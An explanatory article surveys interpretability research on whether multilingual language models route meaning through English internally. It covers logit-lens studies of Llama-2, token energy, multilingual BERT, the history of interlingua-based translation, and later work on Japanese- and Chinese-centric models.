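# Language-independent features in language models and whether models think in English

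## What it would mean for a language model to think in English

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict the next piece of a text. They can answer in dozens of languages, although many were trained mostly on English. In Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, yet the models can translate a French word into Chinese (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*). Researchers call such models English-centric and disagree about what happens inside them between non-English input and non-English output. One popular view is that the model thinks in English and translates just before it produces its output. Another is that it represents meaning in a form that belongs to no particular language, and some researchers hold positions in between.

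"Think" here means the internal computation a model performs before it outputs a word, and does not imply consciousness. It also excludes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because readers can see what language that is in.

Wendler and colleagues argue that if a model routes everything through English, then English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor could influence what it writes in other languages, and perhaps its attitudes too. If it does not, there must be another explanation for why it performs so well in languages that barely appear in its training data.

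### One French question, layer by layer

A model asked "De quelle couleur est la neige ?" ("What colour is snow?") should answer "Blanche". Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are more often split into several. In the word lists that Wendler and colleagues drew up for their tests, 55% of the French words and only 13% of the Russian ones were single tokens.

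The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. This design is the transformer, and the models in this field nearly all use it. Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector at the question mark can pick up something from "couleur" and "neige". A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector it received:

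$$h_\ell(i) = h_{\ell-1}(i) + F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}(1), \dots, h_{\ell-1}(i)\big)$$

The hidden state $h_\ell(i)$ is the model's vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ computes. Only positions up to $i$ appear on the right-hand side because the model has no access to later tokens.

After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, $z = Uh$, and a token scores high when the hidden state points in the same direction as its row. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

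$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If the model predicts correctly, "Blanche" or its first fragment ranks highest. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

A hidden state has the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply $U$ to layer 16 instead of layer 32 and see which words score highest. This method is called the logit lens, and much of the evidence about whether models think in English rests on it. However, a hidden state carries more than the next word, possibly including the topic, the grammar of the sentence or the language of the reply. Any part of the vector at nearly right angles to the rows of $U$ adds almost nothing to the scores, so the logit lens misses it even though later layers can still use it.

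### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that represents one property of the text and is active on few inputs. Single neurons are harder to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, most famously a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for particular words and phrases, and also for sentiments, plans and steps of reasoning. The question about snow might activate features for snow, colours and French text. The snow feature would be language-independent if it were active on the same meaning in any language. The feature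 for French text would be language-specific, as would a feature that helps to produce French words.

A probe is any method that estimates what a hidden state represents. One example is the logit lens. Another probe compares a hidden state with the typical hidden states of text in French, English and other languages, and picks the nearest. The language that a probe assigns to a hidden state is called the state's latent language. As Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) point out in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, this is always an inference, because nobody can look up the true latent language to check the probe's result.

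In an intervention, the researcher changes the hidden states partway through a run and observes how the output changes. This gives stronger evidence than a probe, because a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the state as an intermediate step. The most important interventions for studying language are activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another, and steering, which adds a vector to hidden states to push the output toward a topic, style or language.

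### Four hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that a model has separate machinery for each language. Anthropic has asked whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel inside the model. If so, the French part would have learned about snow only from French text, and it could not use anything the model had learned from English text.

Most people who say that a model thinks in English seem to mean that it pivots through English words. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 article by Rait Piir for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". On this view, the early layers translate "neige" into "snow", the middle layers work out "white", and the last layers translate that into French. People have done something similar deliberately by translating prompts into English before giving them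 to a model, which often improves the answers. The hypothesis is that models trained mostly on English translate internally in this way without being instructed to.

An interlingua is an internal code for meaning that belongs to no natural language. A pure interlingua also favours no language, so "snow", "neige" and "Schnee" would all produce the same hidden state, or hidden states with a part in common, and English would be just one of the model's input and output languages.

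Finally, a model could use a shared code that is closer to English than to other languages, though not made of English words, because its training data contained much more English. Wendler and colleagues chose this interpretation of Llama-2, whose middle layers decode to English words.

The hypotheses make different predictions about the question on snow. Suppose a researcher can read a middle layer, list its features, replace the concept of snow with grass (which should change the answer to "verte", green), or switch the language of the answer from French to German (which should change it to "weiß").

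| | What a middle layer decodes to | Features shared with the English version | Snow replaced by grass midway | French replaced by German midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machinery | "Blanche", if anything readable | Few, such as those for punctuation | "Verte" if the replacement comes from a French run; nonsense if it comes from an English one | The answer breaks down, because the German machinery never processed the question |
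| Pivot through English words | "White" | Nearly all in the middle layers, including features for the English words themselves | "Verte" if the English word changes; removing the English word ruins the answer | "Weiß", while the middle layers still decode to "white" |
| Interlingua with no favoured language | Words from several languages, or nothing readable | Those for meaning, and French shares as many with German as with English | "Verte", equally well from a run in any language | "Weiß", and no language is easier to switch to than another |
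| Shared code closer to English | "White" first, with other languages' words behind it | Those for meaning, with English overlapping most with the rest | "Verte" from a run in any language, perhaps best from English; removing the English word alone does limited harm | "Weiß", though a switch to English may take a smaller push |

The first column cannot distinguish an English pivot from a shared code that merely lies near English, because both put "white" at the top of the logit lens. This matters because the most widely repeated finding is that the middle layers come out as English. Interventions are a better test, particularly removing the English word. If "white" is a real intermediate step, the French answer should collapse without it, but if "white" is only the nearest label for something richer, most of the answer should survive.

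Correct French grammar does not refute the idea that a model pivots through English. Snow is feminine in French, so the word for "white" that describes it must be "blanche" and not "blanc", but the English word has no gender. A model that passed only the English word forward should get this wrong half the time. However, attention lets the last layers retrieve the gender from the positions of the earlier French words.

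Switching the language midway is a good test against separate machinery, but it does little to distinguish the other three hypotheses, since they all allow for it. The two shared codes differ only in how much they favour one language. "No favoured language" is one end of that scale, and a model could fall anywhere along it, or in a different place for each pair of languages.

Different hypotheses can also hold in different parts of one model. A model working in French must process French tokens in its first layers and produce them in its last, so some language-specific machinery must exist, and the dispute is about the layers between. Papers also use the terms differently. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses "pivot" for shared internal structures that appear even in models with no dominant language. This report calls such structures an interlingua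 and uses "pivot language" only for a natural language through which meaning passes. Whether the contents of a shared code would match human concepts is a separate, partly philosophical question.

### From Weaver's basement to multilingual BERT

The wish for a universal code of meaning is older than computers. Descartes and Leibniz both proposed dictionaries that would give every idea a number. Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, brought the idea to computing in a memorandum he sent to some 30 acquaintances in July 1949. MT News International's *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999) describes the memorandum as probably the most influential publication of the early days of machine translation.

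Weaver's memorandum *Translation* (1949) contains both the pivot and the interlingua. Weaver was very tempted to say that a Chinese book is just an English book in the "Chinese code", which makes translation a kind of codebreaking with English as the plain text. But he thought another approach more promising. He compared languages to closed towers on a common foundation, whose inhabitants shout to each other with little success. They would do better to go down to the shared basement, the "real but as yet undiscovered universal language", and come up in another tower.

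Weaver believed that languages share a common foundation partly because of a story from the war. A mathematician had deciphered a coded message in Turkish without knowing the language, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and combinations of letters, and concluded that some statistical properties must be roughly common to all languages. But the mathematician Norbert Wiener had told him in a 1947 letter that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation to be very hopeful. That objection still applies to any interlingua. If French and English divide up the world differently, the interlingua has to follow one division, both, or a third.

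Engineers liked the interlingua because it reduced the number of components needed to translate among many languages. Translating directly among $n$ languages takes $n(n-1)$ translators, one for each ordered pair. An interlingua needs only $2n$ components, one into the interlingua and one out of it for each language. For twelve languages, that is 24 components instead of 132. A Dutch project called Distributed Language Translation tried this for twelve European languages between 1985 and 1990, using a modified Esperanto as the interlingua. But somebody had to write the interlingua down, which proved very hard for anything broader than a narrow subject. The usual fallback was to translate into English text and then from English into the target language.

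Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network, which learned its own internal representation, on several language pairs. A marker at the start of each input named the target language. One version learned from Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples, and a second learned from both pairs in both directions. Neither saw a Portuguese sentence paired with a Spanish one, but both could translate from Portuguese to Spanish, which is called zero-shot translation. Translating through written English still worked better. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, the two versions reached 21.62 and 24.75, while two ordinary neural systems that went through English scored 30.91. From Spanish to Japanese, a less related pair, the scores were 9.14 for zero-shot translation and 18.00 for translation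 through English.

The Google researchers took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, recorded the network's internal vectors during translation and projected them into three dimensions. The points clustered by meaning, with the source languages mixed inside each cluster. In *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, which announced the result, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) took this as a sign of an interlingua in the network. For Portuguese and Spanish, many of the zero-shot translations instead fell in a separate region, and these tended to be worse. The correlation between a translation's distance from its counterpart in a trained language pair and its BLEU score was −0.42.

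The models behind both pictures were also trained only on examples with English on one side. A code learned from such data may well lean toward English, and it would still cluster by meaning. The 2016 result is therefore decent evidence against separate machinery but very little evidence for or against the other three hypotheses. Later systems included a shared code by design. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) added a dedicated component between the languages and improved zero-shot translation considerably.

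Multilingual BERT, a Google transformer that learns to fill in missing words, was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Unlike a translation system, whose training examples are translations that force it to align languages somehow, it saw no sentence pairs and no language labels. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, gave it extra training in one language on tasks such as marking nouns and verbs, then tested it in another. After training on Urdu, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts. After training on English, it labelled 49% of Japanese words correctly. Word order seemed to be the obstacle. Accuracy averaged 82% between languages that put the verb before the object, but 67% from those languages to ones that put the verb after it. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, reported competitive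 transfer of this kind across five tasks and 39 languages.

In a test that anticipates later work, Pires and colleagues also averaged the difference between the hidden states of English sentences and those of their German translations over 5,000 pairs. They added this average to the hidden state of each English sentence and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the bottom layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time. English and German sentences were therefore represented in separate places, but an almost constant shift led from one to the other, as if each vector were the sum of a part for the language and a part for the meaning.

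Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) measured the correlation between the hidden states of translated sentences. It fell with depth, whereas it should rise if the model used an interlingua. When they grouped languages by similarity, the result looked much like linguists' family tree, with Germanic and Romance languages on separate branches. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) likewise concluded that the model's language neutrality is limited.

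The constant shift does not explain the conflict, because the measure Singh and colleagues used ignores such shifts. The two groups more likely disagreed because they measured different things. Singh and colleagues used one special summary token and measured overall similarity. Pires and colleagues left that token out, averaged the rest, and checked only whether the correct translation was the nearest. A modest shared component is enough to find a translation even if most of the vector encodes other things, and Singh and colleagues acknowledged that common semantic features might be present underneath. On balance, multilingual BERT had a shared part and a large language-specific part, which rules out both a pure interlingua and strictly separate machinery for each language.

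In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) studied where the shared part came from and found that shared layers mattered far more than shared vocabulary. Strings like "DNA" and "Paris" occur in many languages and could have linked them. The researchers trained small eight-layer models on two languages each, taught them in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in Chinese. The normal model got 68.3% right, and one with no shared vocabulary got 67.7%. When each language had its own input vectors and its own copy of the bottom six layers, accuracy fell to 34.4%, about what guessing among three answers would give.

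They then compared BERT models trained separately on one language each, and found that a simple linear mapping could align them fairly well, even though the models shared no layers and had never seen each other's language. This seems to support Weaver's hunch about the Turkish cipher. Different languages seem to have similar statistical structure, and a network that has to store several of them saves space by giving them overlapping representations. In 2021, *First Align, then Predict* described multilingual BERT as two parts in sequence, one that aligns the languages and one that makes predictions without regard to language.

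These studies tested whether models represent translations similarly, but not which language, if any, the shared representations resemble. There was no strong reason to test this in a model that fills in blanks in 104 languages, but there is more reason to in the later English-centric models, which write whole answers. Wendler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tested whether such a model uses an internal pivot language.

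## Llama-2's middle layers read as English words

Wendler and colleagues looked for a pivot language by giving Llama-2 word puzzles with one obvious answer and decoding every layer with the logit lens. One French-to-Chinese translation prompt lists four pairs, "vertu" with "德" (virtue), "siège" with "座" (seat), "neige" with "雪" (snow) and "montagne" with "山" (mountain), and ends with "fleur" and an open quotation mark. Llama-2 correctly continues with "花" (flower). The prompt contains no English, but the top decoded word in the middle layers of the smallest model is "flower".

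### Decoding a layer early

A blogger who goes by nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about the GPT-2 model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as leaving something out of the model's own calculation. Every layer adds an update to the hidden state, so the final scores are

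$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_{\ell+1} + F_{\ell+2} + \dots + F_L\big)$$

Here the $F$ terms are the updates from all the layers after $\ell$ up to the last one, $L$. The function "norm" rescales the vector to a standard length just before the multiplication, a step that the simpler formula $z = Uh$ leaves out. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

$$z_\ell^{\text{lens}} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell), \qquad P_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_\ell^{\text{lens}}\big)$$

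The lens is not guaranteed to produce anything sensible. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and rotate them back at the end, which would leave its answers the same but make the lens return nonsense. *interpreting GPT* attributes the sensible output to each layer adding to its input instead of replacing it, which makes it easiest for training to find a network that keeps the same coordinates throughout. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

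This does not always hold. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for several models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In BLOOM, the top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) likewise notes that the method works near the output and often fails in earlier layers. So it is informative if layer 50 decodes to "flower", but if layer 20 decodes to nonsense, that may only be because it uses different coordinates.

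Wendler and colleagues used the plain lens rather than the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, because that training would hide any intermediate English stage.

### Words that belong to one language

The lens returns tokens without identifying their language, and many tokens belong to more than one. "An" is a common token in English, French and German. The researchers therefore needed prompts whose correct next token was obvious and clearly in one language.

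They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and whose English translations are also single tokens. This gave them 139 words, mostly nouns. They then translated the words into German, French and Russian and threw out any that began with the same token as the English word. The French "photographier", for example, starts with "photo", as does "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

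Each word appeared in three tasks. The translation task used prompts like the "fleur" one. In the repetition task, the prompt paired each word with itself, so the model only had to copy the last one. In the cloze task, the model filled a gap in a sentence, such as one describing something people give as a gift and find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers translated them by machine.

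The researchers ran every experiment on all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and recorded two probabilities, one for the correct word in the target language and one for its English equivalent. These can add up to less than one because other tokens can also have some probability.

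A word's score is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens it could begin with, so the English score for "flower" includes "f", "fl" and "flow". Tokens that also begin the French "fleur", such as "f", probably did little to inflate the English score, because the probability of the input language was zero throughout the translation task.

The four test languages had similarly small shares of the training text. *All Languages Matter* (2023) lists 0.17% for German, 0.16% for French and the same share for Russian as for Chinese. These figures are rough because, as *MEXA* (2024) explains, they come from an automatic language identifier, which left a large "unknown" category that is partly computer code. The shares are small compared with English, but Llama-2 trained on two trillion tokens, so the Chinese share still comes to about 2.6 billion.

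### English first, Chinese in the last layers

The translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose steeply in the last five layers. With German, French or Russian as the target language, the English word also became probable before the target word.

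The researchers also tracked the entropy of the lens's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 P(t)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 15 bits when the probability is spread evenly over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. In the early layers of the 70B model it was around 14 bits, so the lens spread probability almost evenly across tokens. Entropy fell to 1–2 bits, equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens, at the layers where the English word's probability rose. It stayed low, apart from a slight rebound, while the probability moved from English to Chinese.

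Wendler and colleagues also mapped the hidden states for German-to-Chinese translation, placing each one near the tokens to which the lens gave high probability. English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters, and from layer to layer the hidden states passed through the English cluster first. This suggests that the middle layers favour English tokens in general, not only the correct word. However, the map's distances come from the same lens probabilities, so it is not independent evidence.

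### The part of the hidden state that the lens misses

Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of the hidden state the lens can pick up, which led them to a different conclusion from the popular view that Llama-2 works out "flower" and then translates it. On their own, the results above seem to support the popular view.

The squared cosine of the angle between a hidden state and a token's row in the unembedding matrix gives the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies along the row. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Token energy, $E$, averages this over all $v$ tokens and compares it with the same average among the tokens themselves:

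$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,\,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,\,u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row for token $t$. A hidden state that resembled a typical token's row would have an energy of about 100%. One at right angles to every row would have an energy of zero and would give every token the same score.

When token energy is low, most of the vector lies in a part that the lens misses but later layers can still use. That part could hold the context, or the fact that the answer should be in Chinese, without affecting the decoded words.

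In the 70B model, token energy stayed mostly flat at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% just as the decoded word switched from English to Chinese.

Energy is the square root of a ratio between average squared cosines, so an energy of 20% does not mean that the lens picks up a fifth of the vector. In the middle layers, the hidden state's average squared cosine with the tokens was about 4% of the tokens' average with each other, and it rose to about 9%. A random vector would also have energy above zero, so the change from layer to layer is more informative than the level. The rows of Llama-2's matrix span every direction of the hidden state, so every direction affects the scores, though some barely do.

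With the three measurements together, Wendler and colleagues divided the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Language on top | Token energy | What the layers do, on their account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% | Join fragments into words and words into larger units ("input space") |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% | Represent the meaning of the answer ("concept space") |
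| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to about 30% | Choose a word in the target language and discard the rest ("output space") |

They illustrated this with a toy globe. All tokens lie on the equator, English ones to the left and Chinese ones to the right, while the front-to-back direction stands for a concept, such as sweetness. The hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token, then turns toward the concept. English tokens point more strongly in the concept's direction in this picture, so the hidden state comes closest to the English word, though it never becomes it. Finally it moves along the equator to the Chinese word.

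### From English words to concepts that lean toward English

Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers hold the answer's meaning in a form more abstract than an English word. The lens decodes that meaning, so the layers must already hold it, but most of the vector points away from all words. On this account, English words score highest because Llama-2's concepts lie closer to English, the language of most of its training text. Wendler and colleagues allow that English could still count as a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

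There is solid evidence that the meaning is present by the middle layers. The right word ranks first out of 32,000 on prompt after prompt, with an entropy of 1–2 bits, which would not happen by chance. It is less clear that the meaning appears only after layer 40. The 14 bits of entropy before that could mean that the model has not yet computed the answer, or that it has and the lens cannot decode it.

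The claim that concepts lie closer to English is weaker than the graphs suggest. Softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If "flower" scores three points more than "花", it is about 20 times as probable ($e^3 \approx 20$). The lens could therefore show English dominating even if the hidden state were only slightly closer to English.

Another possible explanation is that the lens favours common tokens. Belrose and colleagues showed that it systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) notes that the direction Llama-2's unembedding matrix amplifies most is closely related to token frequency.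 Llama-2's training text had about 690 times as much English as Chinese. If the middle layers have some component along the amplified direction, the lens raises the score of every common token, and "flower" could score higher than "花" even if the concept were equally close to both. The clusters on the map, where the hidden states favoured English tokens in general, also fit this explanation. This would still be a bias toward English as an output, but it would not imply that the model's concept of a flower is an English one.

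Token energy is low in Llama-2 even when the hidden state encodes a word the model is about to output. At layer 80, the hidden state at the last position is used only to choose the next token, yet its energy is still only about 30%. An energy of 20% therefore does not by itself point to an abstract concept rather than an English word.

The difference between 20% and 30% is more useful. If the model had finished translating into English by layer 60 and then started again from the English word, its hidden state at layer 60 should have resembled the finished state at layer 80 and had a similar energy. Instead, the energy stayed near 20% while English ranked highest. This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the pivot, in which the model completes an English output and uses it as the input to its later layers. It provides little evidence against a subtler version, in which the vector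 contains the English word alongside the context and the target language, and later layers translate only the English component, because such a vector would also have low energy.

### What the hidden part is for

The "concept space" reading also assumes that the part the lens misses contains something useful, but at least in Llama-2, some of it supports the model's internal operation rather than carrying meaning. Cancedda ranked the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them and called the weakest 5% "dark". Removing the dark part after an early layer of the 13B model made its predictions clearly worse. Most of the damage came from the marker at the start of the text, which attention steps default to when no other position is relevant. When Cancedda left that position intact and swapped the dark parts between different texts at all the others, the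 sharp effect disappeared. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes something similar in GPT-2, where some neurons write almost entirely into such directions, lengthening the vector without directly changing the scores.

Experiments on newer models give more support to the idea that the dark part stores context. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, also left the start of the text alone and swapped dark parts elsewhere. In Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, this reduced accuracy at copying a repeated string of random tokens nearly to zero. A control swap that did equal damage to ordinary text prediction left copying largely intact. They then gave the model passages that contradicted known facts and shuffled the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23. The model had favoured the passage's answer in 88% of cases,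 which fell to 22% after the shuffle and 81% with the control. Its accuracy on yes/no questions about cities, asked without a passage, fell only from 100% to 99%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of cases favouring the passage's answer fell less, from 83% to 65%.

So directions that barely show up in the lens can still matter, and they seem to help the model keep track of the prompt. This fits Wendler and colleagues' suggestion that the part of the middle layers that does not decode to words carries context and the target language. It does not show that concepts are stored there. If anything, the city questions suggest that recalling facts depends little on the darkest 5%, although that is only a small part of what token energy leaves out.

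A direction can also barely change the scores and still determine the next word. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final hidden state of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes affected the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, because the few leading candidates differ along these directions even though the vocabulary as a whole does not. Token energy counts all 32,000 tokens equally, so it could be very low for a direction that determines the choice between "flower" and "花". Xu did not test Llama-2 or middle layers, but the result makes it risky to treat low token energy as proof that most of the vector has nothing to do with choosing a word.

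### Chinese repetition breaks the pattern

In the repetition task, the model only has to copy a word from the prompt, so there is no obvious reason for English to appear. With French, German and Russian words, the probability of the English word still rose first, though its lead was smaller than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need some understanding of meaning to recognise that the task is copying, and that it reaches this understanding only in the middle layers, which lean toward English. With Chinese words, English had no lead, and the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time or faster.

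They thought tokenization might be the cause. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with about half of the French and German words and few of the Russian ones. When a language has its own token for a word, the model may rely less on English as an intermediate step. If so, a vocabulary with more whole words from other languages would reduce that reliance.

The researchers' own results count against the tokenization explanation. The Chinese words were also single tokens in the translation and cloze tasks, yet English still came first there. The researchers also ran the 7B model on Estonian, where only one of 99 words was a single token. If tokenization were the explanation, Estonian should have behaved like Russian. In the repetition task it instead behaved most like Chinese, with the Estonian word overtaking the English one in the middle layers.

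Another possibility is that attention copies the word directly from the prompt without using its meaning. That would explain why the exception occurs only in the copying task, but not why it is absent for French and Russian words. The amount of training text does not explain this either, since Russian and Chinese had the same share, and the exception remains unexplained.

In the translation task, Estonian showed the usual pattern, with English words in the middle layers and Estonian words only in the last ones. This is close to what ERR's article described. The Estonian cloze task was too hard for the 7B model, which never produced the right answer.

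### One word at one position

These results come from single words in artificial prompts, which Wendler and colleagues call "toy-like". The choice of words matters more than their number. Each had to be a single token in Chinese with a single-token equivalent in English, so the test covers concepts that match closely in the two languages, such as flowers, mountains and snow. Wiener's worry about the vague boundaries of words in different languages hardly applies here. A word with no neat English equivalent would be a harder test, because an English pivot should lose part of its meaning.

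The measurements also come only from the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. The model processes "fleur" at an earlier position, which the researchers did not decode. Their results therefore concern how Llama-2 arrives at a Chinese word and leave open whether it converts French into English as it reads.

The basic observation does hold up elsewhere. Mistral-7B gave similar results, Bayazit and colleagues again found strong English readouts in Llama-2-7B, though less English with other probes, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports an English default in the middle layers of a newer model. But repeating a readout cannot show whether "flower" is a step on the way to "花" or a by-product that later layers ignore. That takes an intervention, which some of the same team tried later that year in work by Dumas et al. (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual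 Text?*

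## Other models, and probes that disagree about the internal language

If Llama-2's middle layers decode to English because most of its training text was English, the middle layers of models trained on a different mix of languages should decode to other languages. Several groups have tested this with the logit lens, and their results mostly fit the prediction. However, other probes of the same hidden states often indicate a different language, which makes all of these results harder to interpret.

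### Japanese models decode partly to Japanese

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters each. Only 0.1% of Llama-2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English.

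The researchers reused the translation, repetition and cloze tasks of Wendler and colleagues, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many of the Japanese and Chinese words take several tokens, so they scored whole words instead of first tokens. At a given layer they read the probability of the word's first token, added that token to the prompt, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on. The word's score is the product:

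$$P_\ell(\text{word}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

When the answer was a Japanese word, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English, as before. Swallow's middle layers decoded to a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's decoded mainly to Japanese, with almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks.

French and Chinese answers are a more interesting test, because both languages were rare in the training text of all three models. LLM-jp gave Japanese words much more probability than English ones when the answer was Chinese, and the reverse when it was French. The lens's bias toward common tokens cannot explain this on its own, since English and Japanese were equally common in LLM-jp's training text and only the language of the task changed. Swallow gave probability to words in both languages, but more to English. Its translations between French and Chinese did not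 fit the pattern, with more Japanese when the answer was French, and the researchers could only guess why.

Vocabulary may explain part of the contrast between the models. Llama-2 has no token for many Japanese characters and spells them out as bytes. This tends to lower a Japanese word's score, because the score is a product of more factors, each below one. LLM-jp's vocabulary is three times as large. Shared characters may also affect the scores. The researchers chose Japanese and Chinese words that are written differently, but "音楽" and "音乐" (music) still begin with the same character, so when the Chinese word's score rises, the Japanese word's score may rise too.

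Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. For each language, they took one model adapted from an English-centric model and one trained from scratch on a mixture of languages. In the cloze task, most of the adapted models still decoded mainly to English, though their own language also appeared. The adapted French model had no English in its additional training, yet its middle layers gave French words little probability when it translated. The English in a model's original training apparently still affects the lens results after further training.

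The models trained from scratch decoded mainly to their own language from the early layers on, except the French model Lucie, which sometimes gave English words more probability. The researchers attribute this to words that exist in both languages.

In translation, the decoded language often changed from one close to the source language, to one close to the target, and then to the target itself. When LLM-jp translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, the lens returned the Japanese "準備" before the Chinese "准备". No version of the English pivot hypothesis predicts a Japanese word between the French and the Chinese.

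Some of the team's questions had different answers in different countries. For a question in Japanese about when the school year starts in Japan, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to "nine" and "September", and "四" (four, for April) appeared only near the final layer. The wrong answer appeared in one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. The 2025 study used 49 questions about "our country". When these were in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers, while the Japanese models favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers. When the questions were in English, all three models favoured the American answer.

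September and April are different answers, while "flower" and "花" are the same answer in two languages. So these questions suggest that English training text can affect what the middle layers represent, not only which word is nearest to that representation. But there were few questions, and "September" may be the most common answer to any question about school terms.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to isolate the change of language in Swallow. They took 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms, subtracted the hidden state at layer 26 from the one at layer 40, and averaged the differences into one vector. Adding this vector to the hidden states at layer 26 turned the top decoded words from English into Japanese. Most of the change was in a few of the vector's 5,120 dimensions. In a follow-up paper, *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that the same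 few dimensions control the switch from the middle layers through to the last.

### Chinese sentences, sums and Python code

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary text in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* because lists of single words are artificial. They gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. Before layer 17, neither token's probability was better than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, the English token was more probable.

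They then estimated the overall language of each layer, without choosing any target words. Every token $w$ in the vocabulary points to a language $z$ to some degree, depending on how often it occurs in web text in that language. Weighting these degrees by the lens's probabilities gives a score for each language:

$$p(z \mid h) \propto \sum_w p(z \mid w)\, P^{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

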